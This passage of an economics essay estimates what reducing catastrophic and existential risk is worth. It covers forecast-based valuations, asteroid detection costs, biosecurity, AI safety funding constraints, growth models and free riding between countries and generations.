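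In the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow. The figure rises to 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate, which didn't depend on any assumption about progress, was about 2 per cent, close to the experts' figure for slow progress.

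### What a small cut in risk is worth on the low forecasts

Even the superforecasters' figures can justify a lot of spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to those figures to calculate what the American government should pay for a 1 per cent relative cut in risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3.85 per cent, so this cut would lower it to about 3.81 per cent.

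If a catastrophe kills a tenth of the population, a 3.85 per cent chance of catastrophe means about 1.4 million expected American deaths. Cutting that risk by 1 per cent in relative terms would save about 14,000 expected lives, worth roughly $100 billion at $7 million each. Dating all the deaths to 2050, 28 years after the tournament, and discounting at 3 per cent a year reduces this to about $44 billion, of which nuclear war accounts for $21 billion and AI for $8.4 billion. The same relative cut in the risk of extinction is worth up to $35 billion, because extinction is much less likely but would kill ten times as many people.

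On these forecasts, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 9 per cent to be worth its cost. They assumed a cut of about 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the periods and the definitions of catastrophe differ, but it suggests that someone who trusts the superforecasters could reasonably reject the whole package.

The biological measures do worst. A 1 per cent cut in biological risk by 2100 is worth only $5 billion, so measures costing $300 billion would have to remove 60 per cent of the risk to justify their cost. If the deaths were spread evenly over the century instead of all falling in 2100, the measures would still have to remove about 15 per cent. The case for them therefore depends mainly on their value against ordinary pandemics such as Covid-19.

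The rest of the package, $20 billion for AI and nuclear war, does much better. On the superforecasters' numbers, it would pay for itself if it removed about 0.7 per cent of those two risks. But the calculation is not evidence that anyone knows how to achieve such a cut.

### If the risk never falls

A sceptic can also accept Ord's high estimates and use them to challenge his conclusion. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the world is, the weaker the case for protecting the distant future.

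He starts with a simple model that Ord also uses. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999. Now suppose that somebody halves the risk for this century alone:

- At 20 per cent, the future goes from 0.80/0.20 = 4 centuries to 0.90/0.20 = 4.5.
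- At 2 per cent, it goes from 0.98/0.02 = 49 centuries to 0.99/0.02 = 49.5.

Halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future whether the risk is high or low, because people who survive this century must still face the same risk in the next. Removing this century's risk completely adds only one century. A pessimist should place less value than an optimist on a project that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Lowering it by one point adds half a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

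Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable does not strengthen the case much. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth still gains only half the value of the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

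A fall in risk after a short dangerous period, which Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", would help. The next table shows the gain from cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
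| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but he does not explain how this would reduce the risk hundreds of times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of Ord's total risk estimate, and an engineered germ or a hostile AI could follow the settlers. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by helping people manage the other risks. This is a large gap, since Ord attributes most of the risk to AI. If the danger comes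 mainly from building such systems for the first time, it could fall steeply once people learned to do it safely.

The best reply is that nobody knows what later risks will be. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will last a billion years or that it will not. Even a modest chance of a safe future changes the result. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and that it otherwise stays at 20 per cent. Surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries in the first case and five in the second, or about 105 on average. Halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and so gains about ten centuries instead of half a century.

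Thorstad's argument weakens calculations that multiply a small cut in risk by trillions of future people. It hardly affects Jones's version with one extra generation, and it does not affect the case based on people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to those people alone, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint about ice cream.

### Growth as protection

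Low spending may also be a stage that societies grow out of. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a world in which better technology makes people richer and, unless they take precautions, puts them in more danger:

consumption = *A* × *x*

yearly risk = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or going without risky products. The constant *k* sets the general level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

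A planner chooses *x* to give people the best lives over time. While people are poor, another dollar of consumption matters a lot, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the yearly risk rises. Once they are rich, another dollar matters less and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some expect pollution to follow the same path as countries get richer.

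Faster growth can lower the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. A stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year carries a total risk of about 1 per cent if it lasts ten years, and about 0.5 per cent if it lasts five. In this model, stopping growth would eventually lead to a catastrophe, because even a small yearly risk does so if it never falls.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, existential risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

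The planner in this simulation spends nothing on safety until the risk starts to fall, so a sceptic might argue that spending very little today could be right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this initial period of zero spending a potentially unappealing feature. It arises because their formula limits how much good the first dollars can do. If the first dollars are effective enough, the planner should start spending immediately.

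Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a better point about how to measure the effort. Ord estimated that about $100 million a year was spent specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They offer no total of their own, but think this is probably a great underestimate of the relevant effort, because many precautions guard against both small disasters and existential ones, and because people also make sacrifices that don't appear in any budget. For example, when a rule keeps a dangerous product off the market, the people who would have bought it have to go without.

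The result that growth brings safety reverses in several circumstances. Humanity has a chance of long-term survival only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At 1 or below, people always value extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Below 1, faster growth can bring it sooner. Restraint must also be powerful enough to outweigh the dangers of new technology (β must be larger than α).

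The effect of faster growth on risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new invention is a separate gamble, inventing things faster only brings the same gambles forward. But if doubling the pace of research more than doubles the yearly danger, perhaps because there is less time for testing, speeding up can increase the total risk. A good policy response makes this less likely. Growth can also be uneven. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

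The model's largest assumption is that a wise planner is already choosing the right amount of spending, so it cannot show that present spending is adequate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion, and they note Shulman and Thornley's view that current policy is far from the best. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are.

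This argument also doesn't count against safety rules, since growth protects people in the model largely because they eventually adopt strict ones. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, which still means growth could be too fast.

### Uncertain odds and proven alternatives

Some sceptics object to multiplying a probability by a number of lives. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait decades to learn whether they were right and short-term questions are poor substitutes.

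The estimates vary enormously. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The wording of a question may matter even more. When researchers asked the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. A fall that large would reduce the $44 billion benefit to $44,000. An institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less suggestible, but the tournament had not tested this.

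However, uncertainty about a probability does not justify treating it as zero. Someone who thinks the worried group has a one-in-ten chance of being right about AI should put the risk at about 2 per cent, using an ordinary average. A sceptic can reply that the most alarming estimate determines this result. A geometric average, which gives very high estimates less influence, yields about 0.2 per cent with the same weights. There is no agreed way to choose between the two averages, and the choice changes the justified budget tenfold.

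Relying on tiny chances of enormous benefits is a problem for calculations that count trillions of future people, but much less so for calculations based on the superforecasters' figures. On their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050, a 1 per cent relative cut in that risk would have about a one-in-2,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is small, but it is more than a third of an average American's chance of dying in a car accident within a decade.

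A more practical objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. A reader of the XPT valuation observed that a malaria charity can save a life for about $5,000, far less than the American value of $7 million per life. Counting everyone in the world, a 1 per cent relative cut in catastrophic risk by 2050 is worth $1.1 trillion at the American value, but only about $0.8 billion at the malaria charity's price. The same reader had never seen a real grant for reducing existential risk based on this kind of calculation.

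Shulman and Thornley's package fails this test by a wide margin. The assumed cut in risk would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, sixteen times what the malaria charity spends to save a life. The $20 billion for AI and nuclear war would match the charity's cost per life saved only if it cut risk by 0.08 percentage points by itself, four-fifths of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the whole package.

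This comparison matters less to governments, which rarely choose between protecting their own citizens and buying mosquito nets abroad. The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, less than many safety rules the United States already accepts. The objection is serious for donors, who can give to either cause. A donor who pays much more than $5,000 per life saved among people alive today to prevent catastrophes must be counting on the benefit to future generations, and that benefit is large only if the dangerous period has a good chance of ending soon.

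## What additional money would buy

A small budget is a mistake only if more money would lower the risk. NASA spent roughly $40–65 million on finding the largest asteroids, which cut the expected number of deaths from impacts by about 90%. Work on engineered pandemics and AI has no comparable record. The best-known estimate for pandemics assumes a fall in risk instead of measuring one. AI safety groups were short of money in 2024, but now seem to have a greater shortage of people who can use it well.

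### Asteroids

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects more than 1 km across. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth, and one that size could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, a fifth of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA could not afford a network of new telescopes, so it refitted little-used old ones. It reached the target at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 of these asteroids and thought about 50 were left, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), so they had found about 95 per cent.

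The search was cheap. NASA spent $3–5 million a year on it from 1998 to 2009 and $5.8 million in 2010, so it reached the target for about $40–65 million. The full cost was somewhat higher because the Air Force helped pay for one of the most productive surveys.

The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that expected deaths from asteroids fell from more than 1,000 a year before the search to about 91 once astronomers had found 85 per cent of the largest ones. These are averages over many thousands of years, in nearly all of which nobody dies. Part of the fall came from new research suggesting that mid-sized asteroids were rarer than scientists had thought and that the waves they would cause were less deadly. Chapman (2004) had expected about 150 deaths a year to remain after the search.

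The search for large asteroids bought a good chance of decades of warning if one of those found had been on course to hit the Earth. In hindsight, it has not yet saved anyone, because finding an asteroid does not change its path and none of the large objects found so far is a current threat (Brucker 2026). As SpaceRef explains, once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, it is either going to hit the Earth in the next century or not, and a probability no longer means much.

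That chance was still good value for money. If the search caused the whole fall of about 900 deaths a year, and a warning would always have prevented the deaths, it saved 90,000 lives in expectation over a century, at $450–$720 each. If the search caused only half of the fall and a warning would have prevented only half the deaths, the cost rises to $1,800–$2,900 per life, still less than the $5,000 a good malaria charity needs to save one.

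Most spending on asteroid deflection can wait until astronomers find an asteroid that needs deflecting. In *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015) put the yearly chance of a strike by an object more than 300 metres across at about one in 70,000. They find it hard to justify spending public money now on working out how to deal with one. NASA budgeted about $314 million for DART, a test spacecraft that hit a smaller asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

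The next stage of the search has been slower and more expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for it. Spending on the search rose only after 2010. The yearly figures in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier 2019) add up to about $311 million for 2011–2019, not counting DART. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 per cent of these objects. By August 2025 the share was 45 per cent, based on NASA's figures of 11,373 found and about 14,000 left.

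Telescopes on the ground have trouble seeing objects that stay near the Sun in the sky, so more money for the same equipment buys fewer and fewer discoveries. A telescope in space avoids much of this problem. NASA officials expected the agency's space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to reach the 90 per cent target 15 years sooner than ground telescopes could. NASA has committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion.

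If that telescope prevented all of the remaining 91 deaths a year for a century, it would save about 9,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $130,000 each. That is about 200 to 300 times the cost per life of the early search, on equally generous assumptions. Counting only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people, the telescope would cost about $3 million per life saved, or about $10 million if later deaths are discounted at 3 per cent a year. It is therefore a good purchase for the world, but a close call for a government that counts only its own citizens.

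No planned telescope would deal with the comets that take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. They made up less than 1 per cent of the original impact danger, but the National Research Council thinks they may account for most of the remaining danger once the search for 140-metre objects is complete. We would have a few years' warning of an impact at most.

### Engineered pandemics

In a 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate what money would buy in biosecurity. They estimated the risk of extinction from a survey of experts, from the chance of an accident in research on dangerous germs, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. The three estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They assumed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1 per cent of its level, and concluded that preventing extinction could be better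 value than preventing smaller outbreaks, even on cautious estimates.

The survey gave a 2 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Reducing that to 1.98 per cent, a cut of one hundredth, would save 1.6 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, at about $156,000 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reached much lower costs per year of life because they also counted future generations. On the lower estimates of the risk, the case for spending more depends almost entirely on those generations.

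The assumed 1 per cent cut matters as much as the risk estimate, and has even less evidence behind it. If the real cut were a tenth of that, every cost would be ten times as high. Some biosecurity measures can be partly tested. For example, a government could send companies fake orders for pieces of a dangerous virus and count how many they refused. But it would still have to guess how many attackers a refusal would stop rather than send to another supplier.

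### Money, people and ideas in AI safety

In early 2024 money was a serious limit on AI safety work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had supported the field, had gone bankrupt in November 2022. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarises more than 25 conversations from early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. It reports that donors had less to give, while the number of AI safety projects worth funding had grown dramatically, so an extra grant would do more good than before. Many junior people had also entered the field, which may have had too few experienced researchers to train and manage them.

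Funding has since grown much faster than the supply of experienced people could. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and it reports a shortage of people to assess grants. Much more money could come from the wealth that OpenAI and Anthropic have created. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion published in the magazine Asterisk in July 2026, warns that this money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and would be enough to run 100 organisations the size of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

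Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was calmer, comparing the predicted $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations, which would be hard to build but not unprecedented. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that wealthy donors in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. If he is right, the shortage of people to assess grants may last, because many donors don't want to hire them. Reich proposes that donors give through organisations such as Coefficient, but this would leave even more decisions to a few teams that are already stretched.

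A funder with more money than good projects can lower its bar, the return it requires from a grant, and some funders have done so in global health. In 2026 Coefficient halved its bar there, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, and GiveWell lowered its own from eight to six times its benchmark. If the bars are accurate, the least effective grants Coefficient now makes do half as much good per dollar as before and GiveWell's do three-quarters as much, though both still do a lot of good.

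Returns could fall faster in AI safety because it has no proven product, like mosquito nets, that a charity can buy in larger numbers. Reich suggested that donors who are unsure what to do could support GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, but donors worried about AI have no such default. They can easily fund more computing time, but someone still has to design the experiments that use it.

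Coefficient's grants to Resolution and Redwood Research show that some groups can spend very large sums, but not that the spending lowers the risk. A group could double its staff and produce twice as many papers without making any AI system safer.

More money can partly relieve a shortage of people, since higher salaries attract engineers from other work and training programmes produce new researchers. But this takes years, because newcomers need supervision, and the people best able to provide it are often doing the most useful research. Extra money given this year may therefore achieve little at first and much more later, provided advanced AI does not arrive in the meantime.

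Ideas can also be scarce. The people interviewed in 2024 saw very little work on problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, such as how to deploy them and whether they could be conscious. Most of these problems were not yet defined well enough to occupy many people. A few good researchers with modest grants might do more than a large institute, at least until they have defined the problems better.

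The value of a grant also depends on who makes it. The 2024 summary suggested that $1 billion in a new, independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). A commenter objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing badly. The author replied that if the field had $20 billion to allocate, a second opinion that improved those decisions by 10 per cent would be worth $2 billion. The commenter was still doubtful, because Open Philanthropy would change its own grants in response, and the new foundation would end up paying for things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

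Staff shortages can leave cheap opportunities unfunded in other fields. In 2024 philanthropists gave perhaps $30 million a year for nuclear security, and another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy did not double it. The author guessed that AI and the worst biological risks were still more pressing, but added that small grants in an unfamiliar field take staff time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. Starting a nuclear security foundation might therefore achieve more per dollar than adding to a large AI fund.

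Most of this evidence comes from people who make or receive grants. They know how many good proposals they see, but they rarely find out whether a finished project made a catastrophe less likely. Funders also have an interest in the answer, since a field short of good grantmakers needs organisations like Coefficient more.

### How ineffective spending must be before the best budget is zero

Jones's model of AI risk gives an exact condition for spending nothing. It depends on *f*, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones assumes that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left, so the first dollars do the most good. The best budget is zero if even those dollars cost more than they are worth:

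−*T* × ln(1 − *f*) × *W* < 1

Here *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's baseline *T* is 10 and *W* is 0.6, so the steps are:

−10 × ln(1 − *f*) × 0.6 < 1

−ln(1 − *f*) < 0.167

*f* < 1 − *e*^(−0.167) ≈ 0.15

On these figures, spending is worthwhile if a full year's GDP would remove at least about 15 per cent of the removable risk. Jones's baseline assumes it would remove 50 per cent. He notes that the best budget would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective, or if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

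The apparent error in Jones's model makes this threshold too low. Counting all ten years of cost instead of one removes *T* from the condition and raises the threshold to 81 per cent, well above the baseline of 50 per cent. A higher starting risk lowers the threshold, because *W* rises in proportion to the risk.

| Starting risk | Threshold for *f* in Jones's model | Threshold with ten years of cost |
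|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 81% |
| 2% | 8% | 57% |
| 5% | 3% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 15% |

Two people can agree on how effective safety work is but reach opposite conclusions about funding it if one puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent.

A simpler version of the test needs neither *f* nor the starting risk. Jones values the rest of a life at 120 years of consumption. At that value, spending 0.1 per cent of a year's GDP, or about $31 billion, is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.001/120, or one in 120,000. For $1 billion, the required reduction is about one in 3.7 million. Both figures count only Americans alive today.

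Nobody has measured whether AI safety spending achieves that. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist, count those they have found and calculate where each is going. AI researchers can test whether a new method makes a system lie less often or follow instructions more reliably, but they cannot convert the result into a change in the chance of extinction. A reduction of one in 3.7 million would be far too small to show up in any expert survey. Researchers would also need to know what would have happened without the money, since an AI company might have done the same research to improve its products.

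Jones's assumption that the first dollars do the most good could also be wrong. A half-funded space telescope makes no discoveries. If AI safety similarly needs a large research programme before it produces anything useful, small grants could fail where a much larger budget would succeed.

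## Free riding as the cause

Free riding between countries could explain why the world spends a quarter of what it should on preventing catastrophes, but not a shortfall as large as spending a sixtieth. Neglect of future people could explain almost any gap, but only for someone who thinks the right budget should take them into account. Rivalry may matter more than either for AI and nuclear weapons, because a country or company that holds back can lose to one that does not.

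### The coordination explanation

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply. Even a large country that paid for more safety would get only a small part of the benefit. A world government would still have too little reason to act, because most of the people who stand to gain have not been born. Bostrom thinks these future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums to be slightly more careful, but they have no way to do so.

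Leigh puts the problem more formally in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published. If *M* is the effort that goes into reducing the risk, an extra unit of *M* is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. The probability of extinction, *p*, depends on the world's stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and its defensive capacity, *D*. More powerful AI models and easier pathogen design add to *A*. Research on controlling AI, rapid diagnostic tests and adaptable vaccines add to *D*. An extra unit of effort changes the risk by

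d*p*/d*M* = (∂*p*/∂*A*) × (∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*p*/∂*D*) × (∂*D*/∂*M*)

The first product is the effect of restraining dangerous technology, and the second is the effect of building defences. Both are negative, so either kind of effort lowers the risk. Building defences mostly costs money, but restraint can also make a country or company lose its lead over rivals.

Leigh lists five reasons why those who could reduce the risk do too little. Three concern who gets the benefit: future people have no say, countries can free ride on one another, and innovators profit from adding to *A* but share the gains from adding to *D*. The other two, uncertainty about the size of the risk and the politics of prevention, would apply even to a country that received all the benefits of its own spending.

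### How much free riding can explain

Let *B*(*x*) be the world's benefit, in dollars, from spending *x* on safety. The world as a whole should keep spending until the next dollar brings only one dollar of benefit, so that *B*′(*x*) = 1. A country that receives a share *s* of the benefit and cares only about itself stops earlier, when

*s* × *B*′(*x*) = 1, or *B*′(*x*) = 1/*s*

If a country gets a quarter of the benefits, it stops spending when the next dollar would still bring the world $4, because only $1 of that would go to its own people.

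To turn this into a budget, we must assume how quickly returns diminish. Suppose *B*(*x*) = *k* × ln(*x*), where *k* is a constant, so every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit. Then *B*′(*x*) = *k*/*x*. The best budget for the world is *k*, and the country with a quarter of the benefit spends *k*/4.

Other countries do not make up the difference. A country that gets a tenth of the benefit would pay only if the next dollar brought the world at least $10, and the larger country's spending has already lowered that return to $4. If the smaller country gave $1 billion anyway, the larger one would cut its own spending by $1 billion, because it wants the same total as before. In this model, the world's total spending depends only on the largest share of the benefit that any one country gets.

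The United States is the most likely country to have a quarter of the benefit, since it produces about 26 per cent of GWP and people's willingness to pay for safety rises roughly with their income. If every life counted equally, India would have the largest share, at a little under a fifth, and the world would underspend by a factor of between five and six. The shortfall would also be larger if returns diminished more slowly. For example, if benefits rose with the square root of spending, a country with a quarter of the benefit would supply only a sixteenth of the best budget.

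The next table compares the factor of four with three targets for world spending. The middle target applies Jones's quick estimate, corrected to 0.18 per cent of income a year, to the whole world. Each gap is the target divided by current spending, and the columns headed "left" show the gap divided by four.

| Target | Gap from targeted spending ($3.6 billion) | Left | Gap from the high count ($40 billion) | Left |
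|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice cream market, $60 billion | 17 | 4 | 1.5 | none |
| 0.18% of GWP, $216 billion | 60 | 15 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1% of GWP, $1.2 trillion | 330 | 83 | 30 | 8 |

If only targeted spending is counted, free riding leaves most of the gap unexplained, because it cannot explain why a country forgoes protection that is worth buying for its own sake. If Jones's estimate is right, a completely selfish United States should spend about $56 billion a year on AI risk alone, about 15 times what the whole world spends on targeted work against every hazard. Shulman and Thornley likewise found that their package would be worth its cost even if only American lives were counted.

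The answer is very different under the high count. Someone who thinks that ordinary public health and non-proliferation programmes account for most catastrophe prevention could conclude that free riding explains nearly all of the gap in the middle row. The dispute over what to count therefore affects both the estimated size of the shortfall and the explanation for it.

Free riding is also a better explanation for small countries than for large ones. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so even if it valued each life as highly as the United States does, its benefit from Shulman and Thornley's package would be about $130 billion, a third of the cost. A British government that cared only about its own citizens would be right to refuse to pay for the package alone.

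Yet actual spending on AI does not fit the model. Under the model, Britain, which produces about 3 per cent of GWP, should leave the spending to the United States, but its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of CAISI, the American counterpart. Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, receive a negligible share of the world's benefit but spend more than either institute. Britain may want influence over AI policy, and the couple presumably care about other people. Such motives raise spending above the selfish level, which makes the remaining gap harder to attribute to free riding.

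A country can also delay funding a project because it expects someone else to pay, even if it would pay once it was sure that nobody else would. Two governments that could each afford the project might wait years for the other to pay. This could explain why some projects go unfunded, but only when a government can plausibly expect someone else to fund them. Few governments could believe that another country is about to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on their behalf.

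### Three kinds of public good

The calculation above assumes that only the world's total spending matters. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett explains that some goods do depend on the total effort of all countries, but others depend on the weakest link or on a single best effort.

Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because the atmosphere responds to the sum of all emissions. Barrett thinks this makes it the hardest of his examples. When he wrote, even the United States and China each produced no more than a quarter of global emissions, and if only a few countries cut theirs, some polluting industries would move elsewhere.

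Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. Barrett imagines astronomers discovering a huge asteroid 25 years before it is due to hit the Earth. One successful mission would save everyone, and its cost would be tiny compared with the loss of even one country, so he is confident that somebody would pay. Bostrom agrees that any state with a space industry could build a defence alone.

Barrett's confidence depends on knowing that the asteroid is coming. Before anyone has found such an asteroid, the expected benefit of looking is much smaller, so a country's share of that benefit again affects whether the search is worth funding for it. The expected benefits of NASA's new telescope to the United States alone are roughly equal to its cost, so free riding could easily have stopped it. Congress is paying for it anyway, perhaps because Americans also value the science or the prestige.

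Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease has to stop spreading in every country. When the global campaign to eradicate smallpox began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, nearly all in poor countries. Eradication also benefited rich countries, which could stop giving their citizens a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease could have spread again.

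Countries have a stronger incentive to help eradicate a disease than to limit climate change. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one decides whether the effort succeeds, so it has a strong reason to do its part. Countries that fail to do so are usually unable to. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that. A rich country has a selfish reason to pay for elimination in countries that can't manage it themselves, since more spending at home would not remove the danger abroad.

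Other parts of disease control work differently. A vaccine needs only one successful developer, provided that the developer shares it. UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter of the United Nations' human development report, observes that whether something is a global public good is often a matter of choice. If a company doesn't share its vaccine technology, other countries may have to repeat the work.

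AI safety combines all three kinds. Only one developer would need to discover a reliable method for controlling advanced AI, and others could then copy it. Monitoring thousands of AI systems for misuse is closer to a total effort. Restraint depends on the weakest link, because one developer could release a dangerous system even if all the others refused. Bostrom warns that a single defector could cancel the benefits of everyone else's cooperation.

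Only a handful of companies and countries can build the most capable AI systems, so fewer parties could undermine a safety effort than could undermine a smallpox campaign. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), from Oxford's Martin School, calls for broad cooperation that does not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. This is sensible, because if fifty countries contributed to a safety fund but the leading developers ignored its findings, the risk might hardly change.

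Countries' incentive to free ride also depends on whether they know where the danger begins. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries if those countries know exactly what would trigger a climate catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. Suppose ten countries must each pay $1 billion to stay below a known threshold, and each would lose $5 billion if they crossed it. If nine have paid, the tenth avoids a $5 billion loss by paying $1 billion.

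Now suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and each $1 billion payment reduces the chance of crossing it by 10 percentage points. A country that pays gets an expected benefit of only $0.5 billion, although the ten countries together get $5 billion, so each would rather leave the payment to the others. Advanced AI resembles this case because no one can identify the level of capability at which a system would become impossible to control.

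### People not yet born

The same formula applies to future people if *s* is the share of the benefit that goes to people alive today. With 8 billion people now and a trillion to come, *s* is about 0.8 per cent. A generation that cared only about itself would stop spending once another dollar brought less than $126 of benefit across all generations. On the logarithmic assumption, it would spend 1/126 of the best budget. For a country that receives a quarter of the present generation's benefit and cares only about itself, the threshold would be about $500 and the spending about 1/500 of the best budget.

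That is more than enough to explain every gap in the table, but it can also imply implausibly large budgets. If $216 billion a year is right for people alive today, the budget that counts a trillion future people equally would be about $27 trillion, nearly a quarter of GWP. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) uses an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which would make the factor more than 100 trillion and the best budget far larger than the world economy. The formula is no longer useful at that point, because it ignores how much harder each further sacrifice becomes.

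The neglect of distant generations can explain why the world falls short of what Bostrom would recommend, but not why it falls short of Jones's estimate or Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, because neither of those relies on distant generations.

Whether there is any externality here depends on a question in ethics. Leigh explains that on a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. On this view, extinction would be terrible for everyone alive but would do no further harm by preventing future lives. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value.

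People also care somewhat about the future, if only through their children. Suppose a generation of 8 billion gives each of a trillion future lives 1 per cent of the weight of a present life. Together those future lives count as much as 10 billion present ones, so the generation would spend more than twice as much on reducing existential risk as it would if it cared only about itself. Even weak concern for the future should therefore raise budgets noticeably if people take the numbers seriously.

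Alexandrie and Eden raise a different difficulty. They imagine policymakers who count only current lives and divide their budget among hazards so that the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of lives. Ignoring the future then distorts their choices only to the extent that some losses last longer than others. The losses from extinction are permanent, but those from a smaller disaster could also last. If a nuclear war destroyed half the population and half of all capital, the survivors would have as much capital per person as before. In models where natural resources do not limit the population, they would also have as many children per person as before, so the population would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been.

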